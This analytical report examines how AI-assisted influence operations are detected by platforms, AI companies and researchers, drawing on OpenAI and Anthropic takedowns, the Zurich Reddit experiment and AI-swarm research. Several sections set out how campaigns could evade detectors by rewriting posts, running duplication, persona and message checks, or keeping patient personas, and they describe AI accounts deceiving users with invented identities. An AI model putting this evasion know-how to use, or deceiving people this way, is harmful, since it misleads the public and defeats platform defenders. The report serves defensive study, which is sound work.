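The suggested link to OpenAI depends on several more steps. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client. The firm's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise unlimited donations) whose major donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Landymore describes the links as circumstantial in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*. Johnston is also not a neutral observer. He says the same political network had attacked him personally.

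Leading the Future replied that it had not known about the platform before the article appeared. In a statement quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, it said a third-party vendor had apparently used the platform and that it had ended the vendor's contract. This account supports Johnston's claim of a connection, but only one that ran through a contractor and without the super PAC's approval. The statement as quoted does not name the vendor. Johnston's article includes no response from Hynes or Novus.

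OpenAI says it has neither funded Leading the Future nor directed its work. However, Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes a text message in which the head of the super PAC's sister organisation named OpenAI as one of its four funders. A spokesperson for Leading the Future denied that any of its groups had received money from the company. Even if OpenAI did provide money, that would not show that it knew about Acutus.

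By August the site was still online but had published nothing new since Johnston's article, according to Plagiarism Today.

### Fake bylines without a campaign

Invented writers are common in influence operations. No Bell had an invented expert, and CopyCop used more than 1,000 fake journalists in 2024, according to Recorded Future (2024). But people invent writers for other reasons too. OECD's *Major Publications Retract AI-Generated Articles by Fake Journalist* (2025) reports that Wired and Business Insider removed articles by an apparently fake freelancer. Press Gazette found that the "team photo" of the technology publication LevelAct was an edited stock image. Neither case shows that anyone was trying to sway political opinion.

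Some real writers also hide their names for good reason. The data-centre team tried to harass a Chinese dissident and several Chinese political commentators, though ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the dissident. Critics who expect harassment may prefer a pen name, so a platform that removed everyone whose identity it could not verify would silence some of the people these campaigns target.

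An editor who doubts that a writer is real can often find out by asking for a video call or a reference from a previous employer. If the writer has used someone else's photograph or credentials, the editor can contact that person.

### What each trace is worth alone

The investigations did not measure how often these traces occur among honest accounts and websites, so the strengths in the table are rough judgements.

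| Trace | Innocent explanation | Strength alone |
|---|---|---|
| Recent creation date | A genuine newcomer | Weak |
| Many accounts or domains created together | A new chain of sites; an organised publicity drive | Moderate |
| Administrators abroad | Emigrants, outsourced staff or a VPN | Weak |
| Changed account name | A new brand or owner | Weak |
| Same server address | Shared hosting | Very weak |
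| Same deployment or advertising code | An agency working for several clients | Strong evidence of common management, but not of deception |
| Author nobody can find | A pen name or a private person | Weak |
| Repeated use of other people's work or photos under false names | Careless editing | Strong evidence of deception, but not of who is responsible |
| Same device, phone number or payment card | A family or a social media agency | Strong evidence of common control |

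Only the platform can normally see whether accounts share a device, phone number or payment card. It also keeps login IP addresses, which are more informative than the country on a public profile. Domain registrars and hosting companies have similar records of their customers, but outsiders rarely see them without a court order or the company's help.

Any outside researcher could look up when the French network's domains were registered and compare the creation dates of its X accounts. X was in a much better position to check whether the same few people were logging in to all 250 commenting accounts.

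## What can an AI company see that a social platform cannot?

A social platform can check whether the same few people log in to 250 accounts, but it rarely learns what those people are trying to do. An AI company has their requests, the documents they uploaded and the model's answers, including text that nobody published. Investigators can often use these logs to work out who ordered a post, why, and what else that person ordered. The logs cover only work done with that company's models.

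### Evidence in the logs

Some operators ask for help while they are still planning a campaign. OpenAI gave the name Fish Food to a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, the large Russian Telegram network. The group's main user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could sell to unnamed clients, such as placing paid articles in French-language media and supplying a network of amplifiers. The user also had it edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, and sketched a campaign that might inflame protests in Madagascar. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

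X could not have found any of this in its own data. But a sales pitch shows only what someone hoped to do, and OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the proposals. Requests that the model refuses can also be useful evidence, as with the plan against Japan's prime minister.

The language of a prompt can contradict the identity an operator has invented. A student might innocently ask in Spanish for an English cover letter, but it is much odder to use Simplified Chinese to request posts by supposed Americans, as the data-centre team did. One of the Russian users promoting the International Burke Institute made logos for a dozen Telegram channels, including one that posed as an American outlet, and, according to OpenAI, repeatedly asked for summaries of the channels' activity in Russian.

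Working hours are weaker evidence. In a case that looked more like recruitment by a spy agency than propaganda, OpenAI banned users who posed as staff of a Hong Kong consultancy and drafted emails offering Americans paid work. They were mostly active during business hours in mainland China, but Hong Kong is in the same time zone. Their use of simplified characters, which are typical of the mainland, was a better clue, although many mainlanders work in Hong Kong. In a hacking case from 2025, the users wrote in Korean and their activity fitted the time zones of China and Korea. OpenAI thought this was consistent with North Korea but did not attribute the activity.

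Repeated templates can connect accounts that share no technical details, as in the MEK-aligned network. Anthropic has built automated detection to recognise several operations' habits on new accounts. A match is weaker evidence of a connection if the template has spread. One operator was preparing a course to teach the workflow, and its students might send similar requests for unrelated campaigns.

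Operators also tell the model who they are and what they do. The Iranian users registered with foreign phone numbers and hid their location, yet they repeatedly named their institutions, locations and jobs in conversation. Some of their documents had official footers. Anthropic checked these details against public sources and, for a senior official at the Bina Cultural Observatory, also against technical data from the account. The Bangladeshi operator requested stories with a program named "fake_news_3.py". In a Cambodian fraud case, a user asking ChatGPT for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer".

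Investigators still need to check such statements, because users can lie or boast. One user in the anti-tariff campaign called its accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. The group's prompts also used terms from Chinese police work, but OpenAI could not determine which institution the users belonged to.

An unusual phrase in a prompt may lead an AI company to material that its models never produced. The user associated with Chinese law enforcement described a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", a website that exposed personal information about more than 20 dissidents. OpenAI matched the phrase to the logo of a site it had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, an influence operation that Meta had attributed to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Anyone who had visited the site could have known the phrase, so the match would be weak evidence without the user's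 other reports.

The same user claimed that operators had created fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents before those dissidents could join. OpenAI searched Bluesky and found five accounts, all created on 5 December 2024, that appeared to impersonate Hui Bo, one of the operation's targets.

### One prompt and six accounts

The Fish Food users mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and asked for text in Russian, English and Spanish. Rybar's own accounts posted some of it. The main user also asked for batches of English comments, and OpenAI found exact matches for many of them on X and Telegram accounts that declared no connection to Rybar. These accounts appeared to come from different parts of the world.

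One ChatGPT prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. This is very strong evidence of a common origin, because the six texts were all different and had appeared together only in ChatGPT's private answer. Identical posts would be weaker evidence, since the accounts might all have copied them from a public source. Someone looking only at X would have seen six people making similar points in their own words.

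This evidence does not prove that one person controlled all six accounts. OpenAI could not confirm how the texts got from ChatGPT to X, and some of the accounts that used Fish Food's material also seem to have posted content that OpenAI's models had not generated. The user may have run the accounts or passed the texts to other people, who posted them for money or out of sympathy. X's login records could help distinguish between these explanations.

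On Telegram, the operators used four accounts to post four texts from the same batch, imitating people replying to one another. The second post quoted the first, and the fourth quoted the third. Another time, the main user gave ChatGPT an article from REST Media, an outlet that researchers have linked to Rybar, and asked for comments on the article. Three Telegram channels each posted one of the comments with a link to the article.

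The six tweets are also the closest these cases come to an experiment on reach, because the same model produced all six from the same prompt. OpenAI gave figures for the most and least viewed tweets.

| | Most viewed | Least viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Over 150,000 | 57 |
| Account's followers in January 2026 | Over 600,000 | 827 |
| Views per 100 followers | About 25 | About 7 |

OpenAI concluded that the accounts' follower counts were more likely than AI authorship to explain the difference. AI wrote all six tweets, so AI authorship can't explain the difference, and the batch provides no evidence about whether tweets written by people would have done better.

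Follower counts are a likely cause of the difference in views, but probably not the only one. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers as the smaller one, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. The wording, the time of posting or a repost by a popular account could explain the rest. The larger account may also have had a more active audience, or X may have recommended its posts more often. OpenAI did not publish figures for the four tweets in between, which would have shown whether views rose steadily with followers. A better test would have several accounts of each size post the same texts.

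### Innocent requests and private conversations

Most of an operator's requests look harmless on their own. According to OpenAI, the data-centre team had ChatGPT extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets, all of which a marketing assistant might ask for. These requests became evidence because the same group of accounts also used ChatGPT to write comments in the voices of invented Americans and to edit reports about keeping fake accounts active.

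OpenAI uses the term "gray zone" for requests that could be either innocent or part of some abuse, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website. It says it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated requests.

A user who submits openly deceptive text may have good intentions. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out. If those figures count comparable requests, a system that flagged every user whose conversation contained a scam message could be wrong about as many as three in four of them. Influence operations raise the same problem, because a journalist or fact-checker may paste in a batch of propaganda to ask where it came from.

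Looking at patterns reduces these mistakes but makes the monitoring more intrusive. A company can judge a single request without knowing anything else about the user, but to find a pattern it has to connect that user's conversations over weeks or months, and perhaps compare them with other people's. Unlike posts on X, those conversations aren't meant for an audience, and they may include medical worries, legal problems or drafts that the user decided not to send.

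Even an accurate automated system could flag many innocent users. Suppose a company has 50 million users, of whom 1,000 are operators, and its system flags 90% of the operators and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 operators and about 50,000 innocent users. If employees then read the flagged users' conversations, more than 98% of those users would be innocent. The companies' threat reports do not give the real figures.

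Detection errors put some innocent users at much greater risk than others. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia or China, so the operators there used VPNs, as must anyone else in those countries who wants to use ChatGPT. A Chinese dissident who uses a VPN, writes prompts in Chinese and publishes English criticism of the government under a false name would share several features with the data-centre team. Mistakenly banning that person would take away a useful tool, but a mistaken disclosure could be far more serious, depending on who received it.

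AI companies pass on some of what they find. Anthropic shares indicators such as domains and account names with other companies and researchers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave information about its two October cases to the relevant authorities. Sharing an account holder's identity or conversations reveals far more about a person's private life than sharing the address of a fake news site, which reveals little.

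Keeping logs for a shorter time would limit the harm from mistakes and leaks, but it would also make it harder to connect a new account to an old campaign or to search stored answers for the source of a suspicious post.

### When the work happens elsewhere

If a campaign uses several companies' models, each company has only part of the record. The user behind No Bell, the probably Russian operation in Africa, asked ChatGPT to write prompts for Google's Gemini image generator. The user also had ChatGPT edit a picture that seemed to come from Gemini, and OpenAI found the edited picture at the top of a Facebook page about Kenya. Anthropic notes that Claude does not generate images, so the Bangladeshi operator probably had to use another company's model for pictures.

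In the Russian operation Stop News, the operators typically gave ChatGPT a long Russian text and asked for a video script. For the most elaborate videos, they split the script into two-sentence pieces and asked for a video prompt for each one, along with a French translation of the whole script. OpenAI could not tell which company's model made the videos, but it noticed that a caption in one of them had a French grammar mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation. It inferred that the caption came from the audio and that no one with good French had checked it.

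An AI company can expose a campaign even when it sees only a small part of the operators' work. The operators promoting the International Burke Institute used ChatGPT for isolated social media posts but not for the articles on its website. By investigating those posts, OpenAI found the institute's copied research and misidentified experts.

An AI company cannot see the prompts of an operator who runs a model on their own computers. OpenAI learned that Chinese law enforcement teams claimed to use DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 only because a user asked ChatGPT to polish the teams' reports. OpenAI could not confirm the claims.

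Operators probably lose little quality by writing propaganda with an open-weight model. In 2023, the AI articles on DC Weekly were already about as persuasive as the ones it had copied from other outlets, and today's leading open-weight models are far stronger than the models of that time.

Some operators will still prefer a commercial chatbot because it needs no hardware or technical staff, or simply out of habit.

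### Tips from other companies and researchers

No company sees a whole campaign, so many investigations begin with someone else's discovery. Anthropic found seven of its nine influence cases through its own detection and investigations, and the other two through tips. The table shows those two cases and two in which OpenAI followed an outside lead.

| Case | Source of the lead | What the AI company's own investigation added |
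|---|---|---|
| No Bell | Meta | A manager's edits in Russian, and the stated aim of annoying Donald Trump's team |
| Kenyan political tweets | OpenAI | Orders for exactly 50 tweets, and the same template in retail advertising |
| Radio in the Central African Republic | INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner | Staff contracts, scoring of employees and forged government documents |
| Rwandan election comments | Researchers at Clemson University | ChatGPT accounts in Rwanda ordering partisan comments in batches |

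In No Bell, Meta and OpenAI had complementary evidence. Facebook's records showed that some of the people running the pages were in Russia and Ukraine, and that "Kenya Watchtower" had once been called "Farmtown5". OpenAI could see that one user was using ChatGPT to write posts for several of the pages and long articles for African news sites. Many of those articles carried the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no record of him in Norwegian research databases, and his photograph matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. Meta removed the pages and OpenAI banned the account.

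OpenAI's tip about Kenya was about someone who had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban. Anthropic then investigated suspected coordination in Kenya and found the operator who was ordering 50 tweets at a time. Anthropic does not say outright that this was the same person. In the Central African case, INPACT's researchers also confirmed who was involved, which a company would struggle to do from prompts alone.

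Outsiders can also correct a company's mistakes. In 2024 OpenAI put Stop News in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, largely because British websites appeared to have formed "information partnerships" with it. OpenAI revised its assessment after VIGINUM, the French government agency for detecting foreign interference online, and other researchers showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited flaws in the websites to add material without the administrators' knowledge.

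A tip can also spread an error. If one company wrongly identifies a user as an operator and others act on the tip, that person could lose several accounts at once. A company that receives a tip therefore needs to find its own evidence before banning anyone, as Anthropic did in Kenya.

### Operators who come back

Banned operators often try again, sometimes with another company's model. OpenAI disrupted an operation it called A2Z in 2024. The following year, Anthropic exposed the commercial service that ran 100 personas on Facebook and X. OpenAI linked that service to the actor behind A2Z and credited Anthropic's detailed report with making the link possible. It is unclear whether the actor moved to Claude because of the ban or had been using both models all along.

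The operators of Stop News returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI first banned them in 2024. They produced material for websites posing as the same African and British news outlets as before. They also mixed propaganda with advertising for Russian businesses again, including unlicensed gambling, which fits OpenAI's view that a marketing company was behind the operation. Both habits made the new accounts easier to recognise.

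The operators were requesting far fewer images from ChatGPT than before and putting more effort into short videos with an AI-generated newsreader. VIGINUM observed that their use of AI images had fallen drastically since Meta and OpenAI published their findings. These findings may have caused the change, or the operators may have decided that video would attract more people.

It brought them only a modest audience. The TikTok and YouTube channels with the newsreader had about 1,900 followers each. YouTube listed about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared the videos more widely. The operation's main X account about Africa had 172 followers in August 2025, and no post had more than four reposts.

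OpenAI's June 2025 report lists an operation called STORM-2035 as "recidivist". Anthropic expects a Bangladeshi operator who had already rotated through 29 Claude accounts to try to create more, and has built detection for that operator's habits.

Social platforms have the same difficulty. The Chinese operators who ran a campaign against Sanae Takaichi reported losing almost 200 accounts in the first few days, but OpenAI found similar posts with a revised hashtag weeks later.

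Nobody knows what share of banned operators return, because a company can count only those it recognises. An operator who changes enough habits will look like a new customer, and one who switches to a local model will seem to have stopped.

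## Which signals survive when a campaign checks its own output?

An operator can hide some of the signals that investigators use by having software check each draft for consistency before posting. AI companies' takedown reports don't clearly document such checks, so the evidence on their likely effects comes from operators who gave a model similar instructions, from experiments, and from inference.

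A campaign arguably cannot hide itself by checking its text. To influence anyone, it has to push shared claims to chosen people through accounts it controls. Checking can change how the claims are worded, but the accounts still have creation dates and login records, and they still post when it suits the campaign. If a commercial model wrote or checked the text, its developer still has the requests.

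The argument holds up fairly well for the campaigns exposed so far, but it is weaker against a patient operator. Traces that survive are also useful only to people who can see them.

### Checking the wording

A wording check looks for text that reads as if a machine or a foreigner wrote it. It would remove some of the best evidence available to outside investigators, such as the leaked refusals and instructions that exposed Bad Grammar and CopyCop. But cleaning up text can also leave new traces, like the garbled sentence in a No Bell article that had lost its dashes.

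Rewriting posts can also make bots harder to detect. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Does the Bot Say?*, using Twitter accounts already labelled as human or bot and having ChatGPT and Llama 2 rewrite the bots' posts. Some prompts asked for text that sounded like a genuine user. The most effective version used a separate classifier to score each draft before the model tried again, which is close to an automated wording check. The researchers also had the models suggest changes to the lists of accounts the bots followed.

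The table shows each detector's accuracy on the original accounts and its worst result after each kind of change.

| Detector | Original accounts | Rewritten posts | Changed follow lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotPercent | 75.5% | 64.9% | Does not use them |
| BotRGCN | 73.7% | 70.2% | 59.6% |
| Combined detectors built on ChatGPT | 89.9% | 85.0% | 86.3% |

Rewriting lowered accuracy somewhat, but BotRGCN lost far more when the bots changed whom they followed. The paper's headline figure, a performance drop of up to 29.6%, also comes from changes to the follow lists and is the relative fall in BotRGCN's F1 score, from 0.766 to 0.539. Elsewhere, the paper gives BotPercent a starting accuracy of 84.5% and assigns 75.5% to another detector, so one row may be mislabelled.

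Signals outside the text don't necessarily survive. A language model could suggest changes to an account's follow list that misled a detector. An operator who automates a wording check could also automate other parts of an account's behaviour. Feng and colleagues considered follower numbers and creation dates harder for a language model to manipulate, and did not try to change them.

The rewritten posts also generally kept their original content, according to GPT-4's ratings. Detectors that compare the meaning of posts across accounts could therefore still have caught the bots, though the experiment did not test this. The accounts date from 2022 or earlier and the models are now old, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest.

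Later tests focused on the text. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) trained a classifier on AI-written social media replies and an equal number of human messages. It also measured whether the replies kept their intended meaning, which matters because a post may pass as human only after it has lost the campaign's message.

If a campaign checks the wording of its own posts, that would probably most hinder the defenders who know least about the model behind them. Dawkins and colleagues found that a classifier trained on a model's output could still pick up traces that GPTZero missed.

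### Checking for duplicates

A duplication check compares each draft with what the campaign has already posted and rejects close copies. This would defeat a search for identical text and make comparisons of wording less reliable. Shared meaning is harder to remove, and in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's Telegram experiment it exposed the more active campaigns that reworded their messages.

A campaign that checks only its text doesn't remove the other things its accounts share. Doppelganger's amplifiers added no words, but their targets and timing still connected them. In the UAE-linked operation, Anthropic found that X accounts posted near-identical graphics under the hashtag #SudanIslamists on 4 June 2026. A check that compared captions would have missed the graphics, and one that also covered images would still have left the shared hashtag and date.

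The operators wanted the accounts to appear separate. In internal reports, they called the network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset", yet the accounts behaved alike in public. A campaign needs some of this similarity, because a hashtag is unlikely to trend unless many accounts use it at about the same time.

A duplication check may also conflict with the campaign's need to repeat itself. A short claim has a limited number of paraphrases, so as the campaign publishes more versions, either the check rejects more drafts or the posts drift away from the claim. Genuine supporters of a cause quote one another and paste slogans, so a large group that never repeats a phrase might also look odd. This is a guess, but an experiment could test it.

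The check also requires a record of what the campaign has posted. Investigators who obtained that record could use it to link accounts that had never interacted in public.

### Checking against a persona

A persona check compares a draft with the invented author's biography and earlier opinions. It should catch contradictions like those Alethea found in a network of X accounts. The commercial service that ran 100 personas kept records detailed enough for such a check, though there is no report that it used one.

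Consistency can make an account more convincing to a reader who looks through its history, but it doesn't make the biography true. Dr Manuel Godsin would still have been missing from Norwegian research databases, however consistently No Bell had written about him. Each further detail about his career would have given an editor something else to look up. A consistency check is more useful for a persona with no verifiable claims, such as an anonymous resident who complains about bills.

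Personas that are each consistent can also look suspicious as a group, because a persona check doesn't address accounts that share a creation date or a login.

### Checking against the message

A message check keeps every account consistent with the campaign's message. It could have prevented accounts in the network Alethea reported on from disagreeing about the Epstein files, if those disagreements were mistakes. It could also remove clues to a sponsor, as operators did through instructions for Malaysia Pulse.

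But making accounts agree gives defenders a stronger signal, because many coordination detectors measure agreement. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of how AI agents with a common goal behave on a small social network. Ten campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 agents had profiles based on real Twitter users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign's message and half opposed.

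The researchers ran three versions. In the first, they told the campaign agents their goal but not who their teammates were. In the second, they told the agents both. In the third, the agents also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed strategies, which another agent combined into a ranked list. None of the campaign agents received a plan for coordinating.

| Measure | Shared goal only | Known teammates | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
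|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of reshares | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Reshares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | Not applicable |

Each campaign agent had 9 teammates among the 49 other agents, so about 18% of its reshares would have gone to teammates if it had picked posts at random. The actual figure was 82% even when the agents did not know who their teammates were, presumably because they recognised posts that served the same goal. A defender looking for messages between the agents would have found none in the first two versions, but could have seen whose posts they reshared.

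In the third version, one agent suggested that each agent stress a different aspect of the narrative, partly to reduce repetition. Other agents wanted everyone to use the same key phrases. The posts in this version were slightly more alike than those in the other two, so the first suggestion did not increase variety overall.

Coordination also seemed to help the campaign spread. Ordinary agents reshared each campaign post an average of 0.75 times in the first version and 1.19 times in the third, although comments hardly changed. An operator who reduced coordination to avoid detection might therefore lose some reach.

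The agents had no instruction to hide, which limits what we can learn from the simulation about a careful operator. The simulation was also small, with three runs of each version, and every agent used Llama 3.3 70B. The ordinary agents disagreed about politics, so even without a covert campaign their posts would have been less alike than those of ten agents supporting one candidate. Comparing the campaign's agents with genuine supporters of that candidate would have been a harder test.

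The ordinary agents' real profiles may also have kept them distinct from one another. In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulated Telegram, the ordinary channels were too alike for any detector to work. Accounts with a shared purpose are easier to spot when the users around them have different purposes and writing styles.

### What each check changes

In the table, "observed" means a takedown showed the effect, and "tested" means an experiment did. Most of these operators and researchers changed the text through instructions or rewriting, so the evidence shows the effects of those changes but not how well a separate checking program would work.

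| Check | Removes | Weakens | Leaves alone | Creates or strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Em-dashes (observed); refusals and leftover instructions (inferred) | Detection of bots from their posts (tested) | Page locations and former names (observed) | Garbled sentences (observed) |
| Duplication | Identical posts (inferred) | Matching by words (tested) | Shared meaning in busy campaigns (tested); simultaneous publication (observed) | A central record of posts (inferred) |
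| Persona | Contradictions within an account (inferred) | Readers' suspicion (inferred) | Experts with no record outside the campaign (observed) | More biographical claims to look up (inferred) |
| Message | State attribution (observed); off-message posts (inferred) | Identification of a sponsor from the text (inferred) | Shared hashtags and dates (observed) | Similarity between accounts (tested) |

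If operators used all four checks, outside researchers would probably lose more than platforms and AI companies would, because researchers rely most on the published text. If a campaign ran the checks on a commercial model rather than a local one, it would send the model's provider more requests, which might give the provider more evidence.

The remaining evidence would also prove less by itself, since a shared purpose can't show deception in the way a leaked instruction can.

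### Thirty-four accounts on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts in an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. A person reviewed every comment from these accounts. The researchers set out to measure persuasion, not detection.

The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how AI models wrote 16 possible replies to a post and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament. A researcher then reviewed the winning reply for harmful or unethical content. The researchers' accounts commented on 1,061 posts this way, and the draft reports that forum users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments.

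Human review did not stop the accounts from inventing sensitive identities. In *META* (2025), a post preserved by the AI Incident Database, the forum's moderators listed an AI posing as a rape victim and another posing as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had approved every comment, so their idea of harm evidently differed from the moderators'. Knowing that a human reviewed the output is therefore of little use without knowing what the reviewer was looking for.

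Blending in may also have made the AI's arguments weaker in this experiment. Replies from a model trained on the forum's successful comments to match the community's style changed people's minds 9% of the time, compared with 17% to 18% for the other AI replies and 3% for human ones. But the other AI replies came from a mixture of models, which could also explain the difference.

The persuasion rates are doubtful. The researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts from their analysis because someone had later deleted them. In *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, Alpert and Adams (2025) also criticise the study for not controlling for bots, trolls or the forum's reward system.

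When the moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April 2025, they listed 13 of the 34 accounts the researchers had disclosed as still active. The researchers said Reddit's automated spam filters had shadowbanned the other 21, according to a 404 Media article reposted as Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. A shadowban hides an account's posts from other users, usually without telling the account's owner.

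These filters therefore caught about 62% of the accounts even though a person had approved every comment. Alpert and Adams note that some confusion remains over the order of events. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports that the researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March, after the experiment had ended. The list they gave the moderators separated active accounts from removed ones, so the removals on it happened before they sent it.

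Reddit has not said which signals the filters used. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said only that the company had detected "many" of the accounts. The filters may have reacted to the accounts' age, connections or posting patterns, or to something in the text. The case is good evidence that convincing comments did not protect most of the accounts, but it does little to show which signals exposed them.

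A platform can also remove accounts without discovering the campaign behind them. Lee said Reddit had not known about the experiment until afterwards, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Its filters had caught 21 accounts, but the company had not realised what connected them. It banned the remaining accounts only after the disclosure.

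In one way, the 34 Zurich accounts were harder to link to each other than accounts supporting a single political candidate would have been. They argued against whatever opinion a user had posted, so they had no common message for Reddit to detect. They did share a forum and a habit of replying to new posts, but many genuine members had the same habit.

Reddit now sometimes asks an account that behaves like a bot to confirm that a human is behind it, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality*. This could stop unattended software, but it might not have stopped the Zurich accounts, because a researcher was reviewing their comments and could presumably have passed the test.

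### What Stop News changed and what it kept

The Russian operation Stop News shows that operators can change an obvious habit without changing much else. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) found that, a year after OpenAI first exposed the operation, it used far fewer AI-generated images but kept the same fake outlets and sideline in advertising.

The operators' AI-generated newsreader kept changing appearance during 2025. The operators tried to make their main brand, Newstop Africa, look credible by naming it alongside real news outlets in promotional articles.

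An operator can replace pictures with videos in an afternoon. A familiar outlet name or an old social media account is harder to give up, because a replacement has no followers and no past articles or posts. Operators may keep these names and accounts even when they know investigators have seen them.

Views of the operation's TikTok videos ranged from 87 to 63,300, and OpenAI now puts it in Category Two.

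The case is encouraging for defenders, but it is a biased example, since OpenAI could recognise the operation only because some of the operators' habits had stayed the same.

### Patient personas and AI swarms

The most serious objection to the simple argument is that an operator could have personas post mostly about ordinary life, promote the campaign only occasionally and avoid interacting with one another. This would make their shared purpose, timing and connections all harder to see.

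In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warn of campaigns that combine this patience with automation. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people and platforms in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. They expect varied language and posting rhythms to evade detectors that look for accounts acting in step.

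Takedowns have separately exposed many parts of such a swarm, including the persistent identities of the 100-persona service and the largely automated production in Bangladesh. Schroeder and colleagues' warning is therefore a reasonable extension of what operators already do.

The published cases do not show these parts working together as a full swarm, in which a large group of agents sets its own tactics and keeps adjusting them to audience reactions. Operators mostly coordinated through shared files, fixed batches and schedules. The MEK-aligned network used an automated system to coordinate posting times across its Instagram accounts, and older detectors can look for that kind of regularity.

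Schroeder and colleagues also acknowledge that wide distribution may not change opinions, citing research on Russia's 2016 Twitter operation. The researchers found that 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content, and they found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms from swarms depend on how platforms, markets and governments respond.

Takedown reports cannot rule out undetected swarms, but they give reason to doubt that swarms are already the usual form of influence operation. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) extend the warning about swarms to Africa. There, No Bell and the radio operation in the Central African Republic both reached Category Four mainly through established outlets.

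A patient campaign could weaken the evidence considerably even without eliminating any single signal. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a campaign, and investigators look for four independent signals that are each 10 times as common among campaign accounts as among genuine ones. An account with all four has about a 91% chance of belonging to the campaign. If patience reduces each ratio from 10 to 3, the chance falls to about 7.5%. Each signal is still more common among campaign accounts, but together they no longer justify removing the account.

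One strong piece of evidence could make up for this. If the same account also has a trace that is 1,000 times as common in the campaign as among other accounts, the chance rises from 7.5% to about 99%. A match between several public posts and one private prompt might be that strong. Investigators could not get such a match if the campaign ran its model locally, but shared payment or device records might serve the same purpose.

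A patient campaign also needs more accounts and more posts. To make 1,000 campaign posts a week, it needs 100 accounts if each makes ten, but 1,000 accounts if each makes only one. If the accounts also make ten posts about other things for every campaign post, as in the quiet version of the Telegram experiment, the campaign needs another 10,000 posts a week. A language model can write these cheaply, but the operator still has to register the accounts and keep them from being suspended.

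Some operators already prepare accounts in advance, as with the platform aimed at Malaysia. In a separate surveillance case, Anthropic found more than 255 synthetic accounts and thought someone was probably stockpiling them for later. That project was still at the pilot stage, so it doesn't show whether the accounts would have lasted.

The experiments don't establish how well defenders would do against patient operators. Feng and colleagues let a model improve individual posts against a classifier, but used existing accounts. Orlando and colleagues let agents change strategy, but gave them no incentive to avoid detection. In the Telegram tests, the fake channels followed set patterns and did not adapt after being detected. A better test would run for months, let both the accounts and the detector adapt, and include genuine activists in the comparison group.

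Schroeder and colleagues recommend this kind of stress test, using simulated swarms. They still favour detection based on unlikely coordination, because platforms can use it without judging which opinions are true. They don't expect it to stop every campaign, and see its main purpose as making manipulation more expensive and easier to discover. They also expect attackers to train swarms to resemble genuine grassroots movements.

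That makes it risky for a platform to look for weaker links between accounts, because it would flag more members of real movements by mistake. Requiring people to prove their identity would avoid some of those mistakes, but Schroeder and colleagues warn that real-name rules could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They suggest letting people verify themselves and still post anonymously, though someone could hijack or misuse a verified account.
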